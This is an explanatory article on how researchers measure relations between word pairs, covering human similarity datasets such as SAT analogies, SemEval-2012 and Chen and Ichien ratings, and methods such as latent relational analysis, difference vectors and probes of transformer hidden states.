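# Measuring relations between concepts inside language models: graded similarity, probes and interventions

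## Relations, analogies and the inside of a language model

A relation is a way one concept stands to another, such as "opposite of" or "capital of". A word pair, written with a colon, is two words in a set order that have a relation. For example, hot:cold is a pair of opposites, and Paris:France is a capital and its country. The order matters because France:Paris is an example of a different relation, "has as its capital". In an analogy, two word pairs have the same relation. A:B::C:D means that A is to B as C is to D, as in hot:cold::big:small.

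Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, complete many analogies of this kind correctly. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Training on large amounts of text adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve its predictions. Nobody programs in a rule for "opposite of", so whatever the model has learned about opposites or capitals is in those parameters. When the parameters are public, researchers can record every value the model computes while it processes a sentence. They can look for relations in these values, measure how similar two relations are, and alter the values to see what changes in the output. These researchers take much of their vocabulary from older work in psychology and computational linguistics.

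### Relational and attributional similarity

*Similarity of Semantic Relations* (Turney, 2006) defines two graded kinds of similarity. Attributional similarity between two words increases with the correspondence between their properties, and is high for dog and wolf. Relational similarity between two word pairs increases with the correspondence between their relations, and is high for dog:bark and cat:meow. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, who define an attribute as a predicate with one argument ("X is red") and a relation as a predicate with two or more ("X collides with Y"). The boundary is not always clear, because "X is large" can describe X alone or compare X with some standard.

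Turney's standard example is mason:stone::carpenter:wood. In both pairs, the relation is that of an artisan to the material he works. Turney calls this a near analogy because the corresponding words are also similar. A mason is rather like a carpenter, and stone is rather like wood. In a far analogy such as traffic:street::water:riverbed, the pairs share a relation (one thing flows along the other), although traffic and water have little in common.

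Attributional similarity is broader than the everyday sense of similarity. It includes opposites, which differ in one respect but are alike in nearly every other. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, count hot and cold as highly similar because both are temperatures, and black and white because both are colours.

### Typicality, similar pairs and similar relations

Three graded quantities turn up in this literature, sometimes under the same name.

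Typicality is how well a word pair exemplifies a given relation. Most people would presumably call hot:cold a better example of "opposite of" than red:green. A typicality score compares a pair with a relation named in advance.

Relational similarity can be judged by comparing two pairs directly, without naming the relation in either. In SemEval's shared task *Measuring Degrees of Relational Similarity* (2012), language software had to judge how similar the relation in A:B was to the relation in C:D. According to *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026), participants in experiments by Ichien and colleagues judged black:white to be closer to happy:sad than to happy:joyful.

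Whole relations can also be compared with each other, for example to judge whether "part of" is more like "member of" than like "cause of". Turney and Pantel describe a table that shows how this differs from relational similarity. Each row is a word pair, each column is a phrase that can join two words, such as "X cuts Y", and each cell records how often that pair occurs with that phrase in a large body of text. Comparing two rows gives the relational similarity of two pairs, while comparing two columns shows how similar two phrases are in the relation they express. Lin and Pantel compared phrases this way in 2001 and found that "X solves Y" is similar in meaning to "Y is solved by X".

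Two pairs may be equally poor examples of "opposite of" for different reasons, in which case their typicality scores match but their relational similarity is low. One obvious way to get a single similarity figure for two whole relations is to average the similarities between pairs drawn from each, but the result then depends on which pairs the researcher draws.

The term "relational similarity" can also mislead. When Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) contrast *HyperLex* with earlier research, they use the term to mean how typical a pair is of a fixed relation. For their own ratings, they asked "To what degree is X a type of Y?" about 2,616 pairs. These ratings instead measure how central a member is to its category (basketball is a more typical sport than wrestling) and how clearly it belongs to the category at all. A paper that reports a correlation with "relational similarity" may therefore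 have tested any of several things, and the question the raters answered shows which one more reliably than the term does.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The account below covers transformers that generate text from left to right, and follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

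A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and the model starts by looking up the vector for each token in the text. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there:

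state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. "Activation" is the general word for any such intermediate value the model computes. Because the blocks only add to a token's vector, researchers often picture that vector as a running total, called the residual stream, to which every component contributes.

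An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from some tokens to others. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the matching entries, then add up) measures how well the two match, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the output to the current token's state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head that matches nouns with their adjectives would copy information from "scared" and "winged" into the state at "creature",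 which makes "fled" a more likely continuation than "strolled".

Attention heads draw only on the current and earlier positions. In the sentence "Hot is the opposite of cold", the hidden state at "hot" therefore cannot contain anything about "cold", at any layer. Information about how the two words are related can exist only from "cold" onwards.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each (a common one sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. According to Beckmann and Queloz, this step combines what the heads have brought together, such as "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and adds associated facts stored in the parameters, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. Heads also contribute some stored facts.

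After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by another matrix, the unembedding, which produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the text is "hot is to cold as big is to" and the vocabulary has three tokens: "small" with a logit of 3, "tiny" with 1 and "cold" with 0. The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Ferrando and colleagues point out that, because the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a separate term for every head and every feed-forward block. Researchers can therefore ask how much one head contributed directly to the answer "small".

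### Cosine and rank correlation

Two measures recur in nearly all of this work, one for comparing vectors and one for comparing lists of scores.

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. Take x = (3, 4), which has length 5. Its dot product with (4, 3), also of length 5, is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Its dot product with (4, −3) is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. With (6, 8), which is x doubled, the cosine is 1. Turney and Pantel explain why to ignore length in the word vectors of their day, whose entries were counts of occurrences: a common word has a longer vector than a rare one, even when the two are synonyms.

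Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how far two lists of scores put the same items in the same order. Suppose people rate how similar four pairs are to hot:cold, and give big:small a 9, rich:poor an 8, dog:puppy a 3 and bread:knife a 1. Vectors from a model give cosines of 0.40, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.05 for the same four comparisons. The human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model's are 2, 1, 3, 4. When there are no ties,

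ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here the squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Raising the model's 0.45 to 0.95 would leave ρ where it is, because no rank changes.

Ignoring the exact values is an advantage with language models. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses cosines within each set of concepts but compares the sets by rank alone. It cites earlier findings that between distant concepts the size of a cosine no longer reflects distance in meaning, but the order of the cosines still does.

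### When the words are alike

The pairs cat:kitten and dog:puppy share a relation, adult to young, and any reasonable measure will find them similar. But cats are also like dogs, and kittens are like puppies. A measure that compared only the first words with each other and the second words with each other would give the same high score, even though it contained no information about how a cat is related to a kitten.

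Other pairs separate the two explanations. Tree:sapling has the same relation as cat:kitten, though the words are quite different. If a measure rates dog:wolf, which has similar words but a different relation, as closer to cat:kitten than tree:sapling is, it reflects the similarity of the words rather than the relation. Turney and Pantel similarly point out that masons and carpenters are alike, and so are glass and clay, but this doesn't imply that mason:glass and carpenter:clay have similar relations.

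Turney also tested how well word similarity alone can solve analogies. He used 374 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, each of which gives a word pair and five candidates to match it. For mason:stone, the correct answer is carpenter:wood, and the other candidates include teacher:chalk and soldier:gun. To score a candidate C:D against a pair A:B, he averaged the attributional similarity of A to C and of B to D. Six different measures of word similarity answered between 27% and 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing and 47% for a method based on the phrases that join the words in each pair. Word similarity is therefore a limited shortcut on these questions, but it could plausibly account for nearly the whole score on a test made up mostly of items like cat:kitten and dog:puppy.

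The similarity between the two words in a pair is no better a guide to their relation. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, note that opposites such as happy and sad occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors tend to lie close together, just as the vectors of synonyms do. A high cosine therefore does not show which relation two words have. Diera and Scherp also train classifiers to recognise relations, and they use different words in the training and test pairs so that a classifier cannot succeed by memorising individual words.

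Shared words can inflate a correlation even when no classifier is involved. Cowley and colleagues compare difference vectors, each of which is one concept's vector minus another's, and two differences that share a concept look alike for that reason alone. When they shuffled the labels at random, which removed any true correspondence, the average ρ for their temperature words was still about 0.3, so zero is the wrong chance level for these scores. A permutation test corrects for this by comparing the real score with the scores from many such shuffles.

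### Presence, degree and use

A measure that survives these checks can still support quite different claims about a model, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

Researchers can test whether the hidden states contain relational information by training a probe, a small model that predicts the relation from those states. If the probe succeeds on new words, the states differ systematically from one relation to another.

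Testing whether the degrees of a relation in a model match those that people perceive requires correlating graded human ratings with the model's own similarities. Showing that the relation is present is not enough, because a probe could sort every pair into the right category, such as opposites or synonyms, even if the distances between pairs bore no resemblance to human judgement.

A language model's hidden states contain much information that may not affect its output, so finding information there does not show that the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the sceptic's argument that a model trained to predict text will inevitably contain values that correlate with things in the world, and that such a correlation is not enough to make a representation. They adopt the criterion that a representation must also play a causal role in producing the relevant behaviour. Their example is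 a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set the activation along this direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Interventions of this kind are evidence that a model uses a representation only if researchers measure the effect on the model's output. Diera and Scherp also altered activations, but they measured the effect on their probe's output, so they make no causal claim about the tokens the model predicts.

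## Human judgements of how similar two relations are

To test whether a model's degrees of relational similarity match those that people perceive, researchers have used human judgements from exam papers, paid online workers and psychology students. People answered a different question in each case, so a model can do well on one dataset and badly on another without contradiction.

### Exam questions

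The computer scientist Michael Littman collected the 374 SAT questions on which Turney tested word similarity, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics page *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* reports that 190 came from past exams, 90 from test-preparation websites, 80 from guidebooks and 14 from the website of ETS, a testing company. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped analogies from the exam in 2005.

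These questions concern relational similarity, but the answer key records only which candidate is the best match. For mason:stone, it lists carpenter:wood as the answer, but not how much better that pair is than the other four candidates, or whether teacher:chalk is a closer match than book:word. A model that prefers carpenter:wood by a tiny margin gets the same mark as one that prefers it by a wide margin.

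For comparison, Turney gives a human score of 57%, the average for college-bound students on verbal SAT questions. With 374 questions, a score of that size can vary by about five percentage points either way by chance, so Turney's method, at 56%, did as well as the students. A model that always agreed with the exam writers would score 100%, so 57% is not an upper limit.

### Choosing the best and worst example

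*SemEval-2012 Task 2* (Jurgens, Mohammad and colleagues, 2012) introduced graded scores. It used 79 relations from a classification that Bejar, Chaffin and Embretson published in 1991. The classification groups them into ten types. "Contrast", for example, includes contraries (old:young) and reverses (buy:sell), and "part-whole" includes object-component pairs (car:engine) and collection-member pairs (forest:tree).

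Online workers saw a few examples of a relation, such as flower:tulip, emotion:rage and poem:sonnet, picked the description that fitted them ("Y is a kind/type/instance of X"), and wrote four more pairs. This produced 3,218 different pairs, about 41 per relation. A second group then saw four of these pairs at a time and chose the best and worst examples of the relation, a format called MaxDiff.

A pair's score is the percentage of its appearances in which workers chose it as the best example, minus the percentage in which they chose it as the worst. The four pairs below come from one of the real questions, but the counts are invented and assume that 20 workers answered.

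| Word pair | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| weapon:spear | 9 | 1 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
| bird:swan | 7 | 1 | 35 − 5 = 30 |
| automobile:van | 4 | 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| hair:brown | 0 | 16 | 0 − 80 = −80 |

The scores for "an X is made from a collection of Y" include 51.7 for bouquet:flower, 37.3 for library:book, 23.6 for herd:cow, −7.5 for beach:sand and −32.8 for garden:plot.

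The four scores in the table always add up to zero because every question has one best and one worst choice. A pair's score therefore depends on the other pairs it is compared with. A good pair would score below zero among excellent ones, so a 40 in one relation can't be compared with a 40 in another. A score near zero could mean that nobody chose the pair, or that half the workers thought it the best example and half the worst.

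The competing systems also scored the pairs. The organisers compared each system's ranking with the workers' ranking, using Spearman's ρ, and checked how often the system's highest and lowest scores matched the workers' choices of best and worst. The winning entry, a naive Bayes classifier by Rink and Harabagiu, had an average ρ of about 0.23 and matched about 39% of the workers' choices. Their other system reached 0.116 and 34.7%, according to ACL's *SemEval-2012 Task 2 (State of the art)*. That was hardly better than a baseline that measured only how strongly the two words in a pair are associated, which reached 0.112 and 33.9%. Random scores gave 0.018 and 31.2%. The word pairs and their scores remain in use, though the systems' results are now of historical interest.

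SemEval's task page describes the aim as comparing a pair with a reference pair, which would be relational similarity. But the workers judged how good an example each pair was of a relation, which is typicality. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) give two reasons not to treat the scores as similarities to the model examples. First, typicality also reflects other things, such as how readily people produce a word. Second, the instructions directed workers to the relation, so their choices may have had little to do with the particular examples they saw.

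### Rating two pairs against each other

Chen and colleagues therefore collected ratings of relational similarity directly. Participants saw two word pairs side by side and rated how similar their relationships were, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). The instructions gave kitten:cat and chick:chicken as an example of similar relationships, and chick:chicken and hen:rooster as an example of dissimilar ones.

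The 3,218 pairs allowed more than five million comparisons, too many to rate, so the researchers took one relation from each of the ten types and drew 30 of its pairs at random. Each set of 30 pairs gave 435 comparisons, for a total of 4,350 across the ten relations. To encourage participants to use the whole scale, the researchers added 925 comparisons between different relations of the same type (such as an object and its component against a collection and its member) and 925 between relations of different types. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 665 participants remained, and each comparison had about 10.7 ratings on average.

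The average rating was 5.01 when two word pairs shared a relation, 4.02 when their relations differed but were of the same type, and 2.70 when the types differed, so people's judgements broadly follow the 1991 classification. But the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of about 2, more than the difference between neighbouring averages. Two pairs classified as "contrary" may not seem especially alike to people. This variation within a relation makes the dataset useful for testing degrees of similarity.

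### When the order of the pairs matters

In that experiment, the pairs were randomly placed on the left or right, so the average rating hides any effect of order. Chen and colleagues looked for one in a second experiment. Participants saw one pair and thought about its relation, then after 0.6 seconds saw the other pair and rated how similar the two relations were. They drew 500 comparisons at random from the SemEval pairs and collected about 50 ratings for each comparison in each order.

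For 77 of the 500 comparisons, ratings differed significantly between the two orders at the 5% level. If order never mattered, about 25 would differ this much by chance, so roughly one comparison in ten seems to have a real asymmetry large enough for this experiment to detect. If ratings varied as much as in the first experiment, a difference had to reach about 0.8 of a point to be significant, so smaller asymmetries would have been missed.

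In one of the clearest cases, the average similarity rating for angry:smile and exhausted:run was 4.76 when angry:smile came first and 2.36 when exhausted:run came first. Chen and colleagues suggest that people find a relation in the first pair and then check whether it fits the second. With angry:smile first, the relation is that people in this state have no wish to do the thing named, which is also true of exhaustion and running. With exhausted:run first, the more obvious relation is that running causes exhaustion, which doesn't fit angry:smile because smiling doesn't cause anger.

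Cosine similarity cannot reproduce this effect of order, because swapping the vectors for the two relations changes neither their dot product nor the product of their lengths. The ordinary distance between two points is also the same in either order. A model that uses either measure therefore predicts one rating for both orders, whatever the vectors are. For angry:smile and exhausted:run, the best single prediction is 3.56, which is 1.2 points away from each of the human averages.

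The argument assumes that each word pair has one fixed vector. That was true of word2vec and GloVe, the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, which assign a single vector to every word. In a language model, the hidden states for a word depend on the text before it. If a researcher puts both pairs in one prompt and then swaps their order, each pair's vector will change, and the cosine between them may change too, even though the formula is symmetric. If the researcher instead runs each pair in a separate prompt and saves one vector for each, the cosine will again be the same in either order.

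### When a pair has two relations

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. So if x is close to y and y is close to z, x can't be very far from z.

Chen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs that they expected to break this rule. In one set, nurse:patient is a good match for mother:baby, since both involve care, and mother:baby is a good match for frog:tadpole, since both involve a parent and its young. But nurse:patient and frog:tadpole have little in common. Sixty participants rated how good the analogies were, again from 1 to 7. The two analogies involving the middle pair (mother:baby in this example) averaged 5.44 and 5.43, while the one between the outer pairs averaged 2.99. Because the researchers designed the sets to produce this pattern, the result shows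 that such cases exist but not how common they are.

The difference vectors from word2vec and GloVe did not show the pattern, since their cosines were not significantly lower for the outer pairs than for the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that better vectors could not solve either the asymmetry problem or the triangle inequality problem.

This seems too strong for the triangle inequality. Suppose a vector has one entry for "cares for" and one for "is the parent of", and give nurse:patient (1, 0), mother:baby (1, 1) and frog:tadpole (0, 1). Mother:baby then has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two pairs, which have a cosine of 0 with each other. Human ratings follow the same pattern. The triangle inequality does apply to the angles between vectors, but it allows two angles of 45° and a third of 90°. Whether the average human ratings break the inequality also depends on how one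 turns a rating into a distance. They break it if the distance is 7 minus the rating, because 4.01 is more than 1.56 + 1.57, but not if it is 10 minus the rating, because 7.01 is less than 4.56 + 4.57. The asymmetry is a more serious problem for a cosine, since no choice of fixed vectors or of scale removes it.

### Arranging pairs on a screen

Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (*Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*, 2022) used a method that requires far fewer separate judgements. Their participants, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw up to 20 word pairs at once and dragged them around a circle on the screen, placing pairs with similar relations close together. The software then selected a new set, favouring pairs with the weakest evidence so far. It rescaled the distances from each round so that they could be combined, and updated its estimate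 for every comparison. Participants completed an average of about 20 rounds within a 20-minute limit.

Each of the two experiments used 27 word pairs from the SemEval data, which gives 351 comparisons between pairs. The word pairs covered three types of relation, with three relations per type and three highly typical pairs per relation. Each participant's results formed a table with a row and a column for every word pair, with each cell giving the dissimilarity of two pairs. The researchers then averaged the tables.

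The first experiment, with 95 participants, covered the types "similar", "contrast" and "cause-purpose". The three types were clearly separate in the averaged table. People also distinguished relations within each type. The pairs east:west, front:back and north:south were on average 0.021 apart from each other and 0.036 from the other contrast pairs (the units are arbitrary). Eight of the nine relations stood out from their neighbours in this way. The exception was the relation between an action and its goal, such as study:learn.

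The second experiment had 94 participants and covered "class inclusion", "part-whole" and "space-time", with nouns only. The classification fitted less well here. Participants did not distinguish the three kinds of class inclusion (e.g. tree:oak, tool:hammer and furniture:chairs). They did distinguish the three "space-time" relations (e.g. mill:flour, bank:river and childhood:toys) but did not group them together.

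These tables measure relational similarity, and they also come closest to comparing whole relations. A researcher can compare any two relations by averaging the nine dissimilarities between their pairs. However, three pairs are a small sample of a relation, and similarity between the words themselves can distort the result. The tightest group in either experiment, at 0.016, was childhood:toys, girlhood:dolls and infancy:pacifier, whose words are very similar.

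Ichien and colleagues tested how much of the pattern came from the individual words. They joined the word2vec vectors of the two words in each pair end to end and compared the results with the tables of human judgements. The correlation (Pearson's r, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks) was 0.387 in the first experiment and 0.602 in the second. A model could therefore score 0.6 on the second table without any information about relations. Their own model, BART, learns relations from labelled examples and describes a word pair by its probability of belonging to each of the 79 relations. After they removed the part of BART's predictions that word similarity could explain, it still correlated with the judgements at 0.439 and 0.571. These figures fell to 0.237 and 0.400 when they also kept the test pairs out of its training data, but the remaining correlation shows that people's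 arrangements reflect relations as well as words.

Because participants arrange pairs on a flat screen, the method also forces the distances to be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, whatever the participant thinks. Someone who found nurse:patient close to mother:baby, and mother:baby close to frog:tadpole, would have to place nurse:patient fairly near frog:tadpole or place mother:baby too far from one of them. Combining many rounds can reduce this problem, but the tables are still poorly suited to detecting the effects that Chen and colleagues found.

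### How far people agree

If raters disagree, the average of their ratings is partly noise, and no model can predict noise. The agreement between raters therefore limits the score that even a perfect model could expect. When the disagreement is random, two standard formulas give the limit. Let r̄ be the average correlation between two individual raters, and k the number of raters for each item. Then the reliability of the average rating is

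R = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

and the highest correlation a model can expect is √R. With ten raters who correlate at only 0.2, R is 0.71 and the ceiling is 0.85. If they correlate at 0.4, the ceiling is 0.93. With a single rater at 0.4, it is only 0.63. A model's correlation of 0.6 could thus be nearly perfect or well short of it, depending on who did the rating and how many of them there were.

People can agree closely on graded questions about relations. For the HyperLex dataset, Vulić and colleagues asked raters to what degree X is a type of Y, and found correlations of around 0.85 between raters. But the raters were judging a single, familiar relation, and the word pairs ranged from clear cases to pairs with some other relation. People would presumably find it harder to compare two unnamed relations.

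Chen and colleagues do not report a coefficient of agreement, and one can't be calculated from their standard deviations, which mix disagreement between raters with real differences between comparisons. With just over ten ratings per comparison, the noise ceiling for the whole dataset could well be around 0.9. It will be lower for comparisons within one relation, because the real differences there are smaller but the noise is no smaller.

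In the SemEval data, agreement is easiest to see at the extremes. A score of 51.7 means that workers chose bouquet:flower as the best of four in at least 51.7% of its appearances, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The middle of the ranking is less reliable. If a pair appeared 40 times, a single vote would change its score by 2.5 points, far more than the gap between troop:soldier (21.1) and paragraph:word (20.7). A model's Spearman's ρ therefore falls when it orders pairs differently from the workers, even where a few more votes might have reversed the workers' order.

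The Ichien tables average judgements from more than 90 people, which removes most of the random noise. Ichien and colleagues don't report a ceiling on how well a model could correlate with these averages. Vectors from a language model's attention heads later reached correlations of 0.788 and 0.831 with the two tables, which suggests that the ceiling is high.

Some of the disagreement between participants was systematic. Ichien and colleagues divided each participant's average distance between types by the average distance within types. A value of 1 means the person did not separate the types at all. In the first experiment, values ranged from 1.00 to 2.6. Participants with higher scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, tended to separate the types more sharply (r = 0.364 in the first experiment and 0.410 in the second). BART's predictions also matched these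 participants' arrangements better. A model can therefore correlate well with the averaged table and still describe many individual participants' judgements poorly.

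## Relation vectors computed from word pairs

To compare a model with these human judgements, researchers need a similarity score for any two word pairs. They usually give each pair its own vector and take the cosine of the two vectors. Early methods built a pair's vector from the phrases that join its words in a large body of text. Later methods subtract one word's vector from the other's, or train a language model to output a vector for the pair.

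### Counting joining phrases

Text in which two words occur close together often shows how they are related, as "traffic in the street" does for traffic and street. Turney and Littman used this fact in the method that answered 47% of the SAT questions. They chose 64 joining terms, such as "of", "for" and "to", and put the two words around each term in both orders, which gave 128 phrases per pair. They then used the AltaVista search engine to count the web pages containing each phrase, and took the logarithms of the 128 counts as the pair's vector.

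In *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, Turney (2004) replaced the fixed list with patterns that a program finds in the text. His later account of Latent Relational Analysis (LRA) illustrates the whole procedure with the pair quart:volume.

Quart and volume rarely occur together, so the program first looks for similar pairs that are more common. It takes the ten words most similar to each from a thesaurus and substitutes them one at a time to form 20 alternative pairs. It then keeps the three pairs whose words most often occur together within a five-word stretch of a corpus of about 50 billion words. These are liter:volume, gallon:volume and pumping:volume, though the last is less helpful.

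The program then collects every phrase of up to five words that begins with one word of a pair and ends with the other. It turns each phrase into patterns by replacing the pair's words with X and Y, and some, all or none of the words between them with wild cards. For example, "quart of spray volume" gives "X of spray Y", "X of * Y", "X * spray Y" and "X * * Y". The 4,000 patterns that fit the most pairs become the columns of a table like the one Turney and Pantel describe, with a row for each pair. Each pattern has a separate column for each order of X and Y. In the row for quart:volume, the count is ten for "volume in quarts" and four for "quarts in volume".

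Some patterns fit almost any pair and so carry little information. LRA replaces each count x with w log(x + 1), where the weight w depends on how evenly the pattern's occurrences spread over the rows:

w = 1 − H / log m, with H = −Σ p log p

Here m is the number of rows, and p is the share of the pattern's occurrences that belong to a given row. The weight ranges from 0, for a pattern that occurs equally often with every pair, to 1, for a pattern that occurs with only one pair.

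Most cells in the table are zero, often because a sensible phrase happens not to occur in the corpus. To reduce this problem, LRA applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the table as a sum of simple components, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. Turney keeps only the 300 strongest components. The small table below, with invented counts and no weighting, shows the effect of keeping two of three components.

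| Word pair | "Y in Xs" | "Y measured in Xs" | "X or Y" | Row after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quart:volume | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| mile:distance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| gallon:volume | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| hot:cold | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

Before smoothing, quart:volume and mile:distance share no pattern, so their cosine is 0. But gallon:volume occurs with the patterns of both pairs, which is evidence that those patterns mean much the same thing. After smoothing, the cosine of quart:volume and mile:distance is 1, and both still have a cosine of 0 with hot:cold.

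Finally, LRA compares the rows for the four versions of quart:volume, counting the original, with the rows for the four versions of mile:distance, which makes 16 comparisons. The two original pairs have a cosine of 0.525. LRA discards the six comparisons that score lower, including all four that involve pumping:volume, and averages the other ten to get 0.677. The next best candidate in this SAT question, friction:heat, scores 0.428, so LRA gets the question right.

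Turney reports that LRA answered 210 questions correctly over the whole set, or 56%, which is nine points above the earlier method and level with the students. LRA skipped four questions because it found no phrases for the pair in the question. Turney also tried picking the candidate whose two words occur together most often. That strategy scored 12%, well below the 20% expected from guessing, so the exam writers had apparently included wrong answers whose words are strongly associated. LRA succeeds because it records which phrases join the words as well as how many there are.

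LRA took almost nine days to process the 374 questions, and more than half of that time was spent finding the phrases. It can't produce a vector for a pair whose words never occur near each other. Its vectors also describe a collection of text, so they can't show how a language model represents anything.

### Difference vectors and the parallelogram

A pair's vector can also come from separate vectors for its two words, which need not occur together anywhere. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this in 1973. They placed animal names in a space by multidimensional scaling, a technique that turns judgements of similarity into distances, and represented the relation in a pair A:B by the difference vector v_B − v_A. To complete an analogy such as rat:pig::goat:?, their parallelogram model adds the difference to the third word and looks for the word nearest to the result:

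v_D ≈ v_C + v_B − v_A

According to Chen and colleagues, the idea had only a few successful applications for 40 years. Then word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) used the words that occur near one another in text to learn vectors for very large vocabularies. In a famous example, subtracting the "man" vector from the "king" vector and adding the "woman" vector gave a point close to the "queen" vector.

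Suppose that vectors have only two entries, with man at (2, 1), woman at (2, 2) and king at (6, 1). The difference woman − man is (0, 1), so the model predicts (6, 2) for man:woman::king:?. If queen is exactly at (6, 2), the four words form a perfect parallelogram. Real vectors fit less exactly, so suppose instead that queen is at (7, 3). The difference queen − king is now (1, 2), and its cosine with (0, 1) is 2/√5, or 0.89. The two relations are still very similar by this measure, even though the second difference is more than twice as long as the first. The cosine ignores length, whereas the original model required both length and direction to match.

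Chen and colleagues used the relational similarity ratings they had collected to test two ways of comparing difference vectors: cosine and straight-line distance, which takes length into account. The results depended heavily on the type of relation. Cosine did best on "case relations" (soldier:gun) and failed completely on "similar" (car:auto), "contrast" (old:young) and "non-attribute" (fire:cold). Distance did better on "contrast" and "non-attribute", though still worse than on most other types, and did very well on "space-time" (library:book).

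Difference vectors are likely to represent opposites and synonyms poorly, because both relations hold in either direction, but a difference vector changes sign when the words are swapped. Hot:cold and cold:hot are equally good examples of opposites, yet their difference vectors have a cosine of −1. If people list opposites in no consistent order, the difference vectors will have no common direction, even if each pair is a perfect example. The difference vectors of synonyms are also likely to be short, so small errors in the word vectors can change their direction a great deal.

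### What the completion test rewards

Much of the early enthusiasm for difference vectors came from the completion test, in which a program calculates v_C + v_B − v_A and looks up the nearest word. In the second version of the example above, the nearest word to (6, 2) is king, at a distance of 1, while queen is 1.41 away. Queen would still be chosen and counted as correct, because the test's rules exclude the three words in the question, including king.

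Linzen showed in 2016 that this is a general problem. According to the summary in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), the predicted point often lies closest to one of the input words, so the expected answer comes first only because the exclusion rule removes those words.

The distance from the predicted point to C is always the length of B − A. When A and B have similar vectors, the predicted point is therefore close to C, and once C itself is excluded, the answer is likely to be one of C's close neighbours. If queen is among the closest neighbours of king, adding almost any short vector to king could produce the right answer, so a correct completion is no evidence that the vectors contain the relation between man and woman. In related work from 2017, Rogers, Drozd and Li found that success on these tests depends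 more on how similar the words in the question are to one another than on the relation itself.

A multiple-choice test doesn't need the exclusion rule, because a program can compare the difference vector of the given pair with that of each candidate pair, but word similarity still influences the results. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023), in *RelBERT*, tested difference vectors from fastText, a method similar to word2vec, on several multiple-choice question sets. The vectors answered 94.6% of questions correctly on a set derived from Google's analogy test but only 47.1% of the SAT questions, fewer than LRA had answered nearly two decades earlier. On BATS, another collection, they answered 88.5% of questions about word forms (neat:neater) and 34.0% of questions about word meaning (elephant:herd), where chance is 25%.

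The wrong answers in the Google set help explain the gap. For Paris:France, they can include a pair of capitals (Rome:Oslo), a pair of countries (Germany:Canada) and a country with its currency (Argentina:peso). Only the correct answer has a capital first and a country second, so word similarity alone is enough to find it.

### Do people complete parallelograms?

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) asked whether the parallelogram model describes people's answers to analogy problems. They collected 26,265 human completions of 846 problems and compared the model with two simpler rules, which Sadler and Shoben had proposed in 1993. For a problem A:B::C:D, one rule ignores A and B and ranks possible answers by their similarity to C. The other rule looks for D among the near neighbours of C if A is more like B, and among the near neighbours of B if A is more like C. For man:woman::king:?, this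 second rule would look for words close to king, regardless of their direction from it.

Liu and colleagues reported that the parallelogram model tended to pick out the most popular human answers, but the simpler rules accounted better for the full range of answers. Peterson and colleagues concluded that people may not use anything like the parallelogram to generate analogies.

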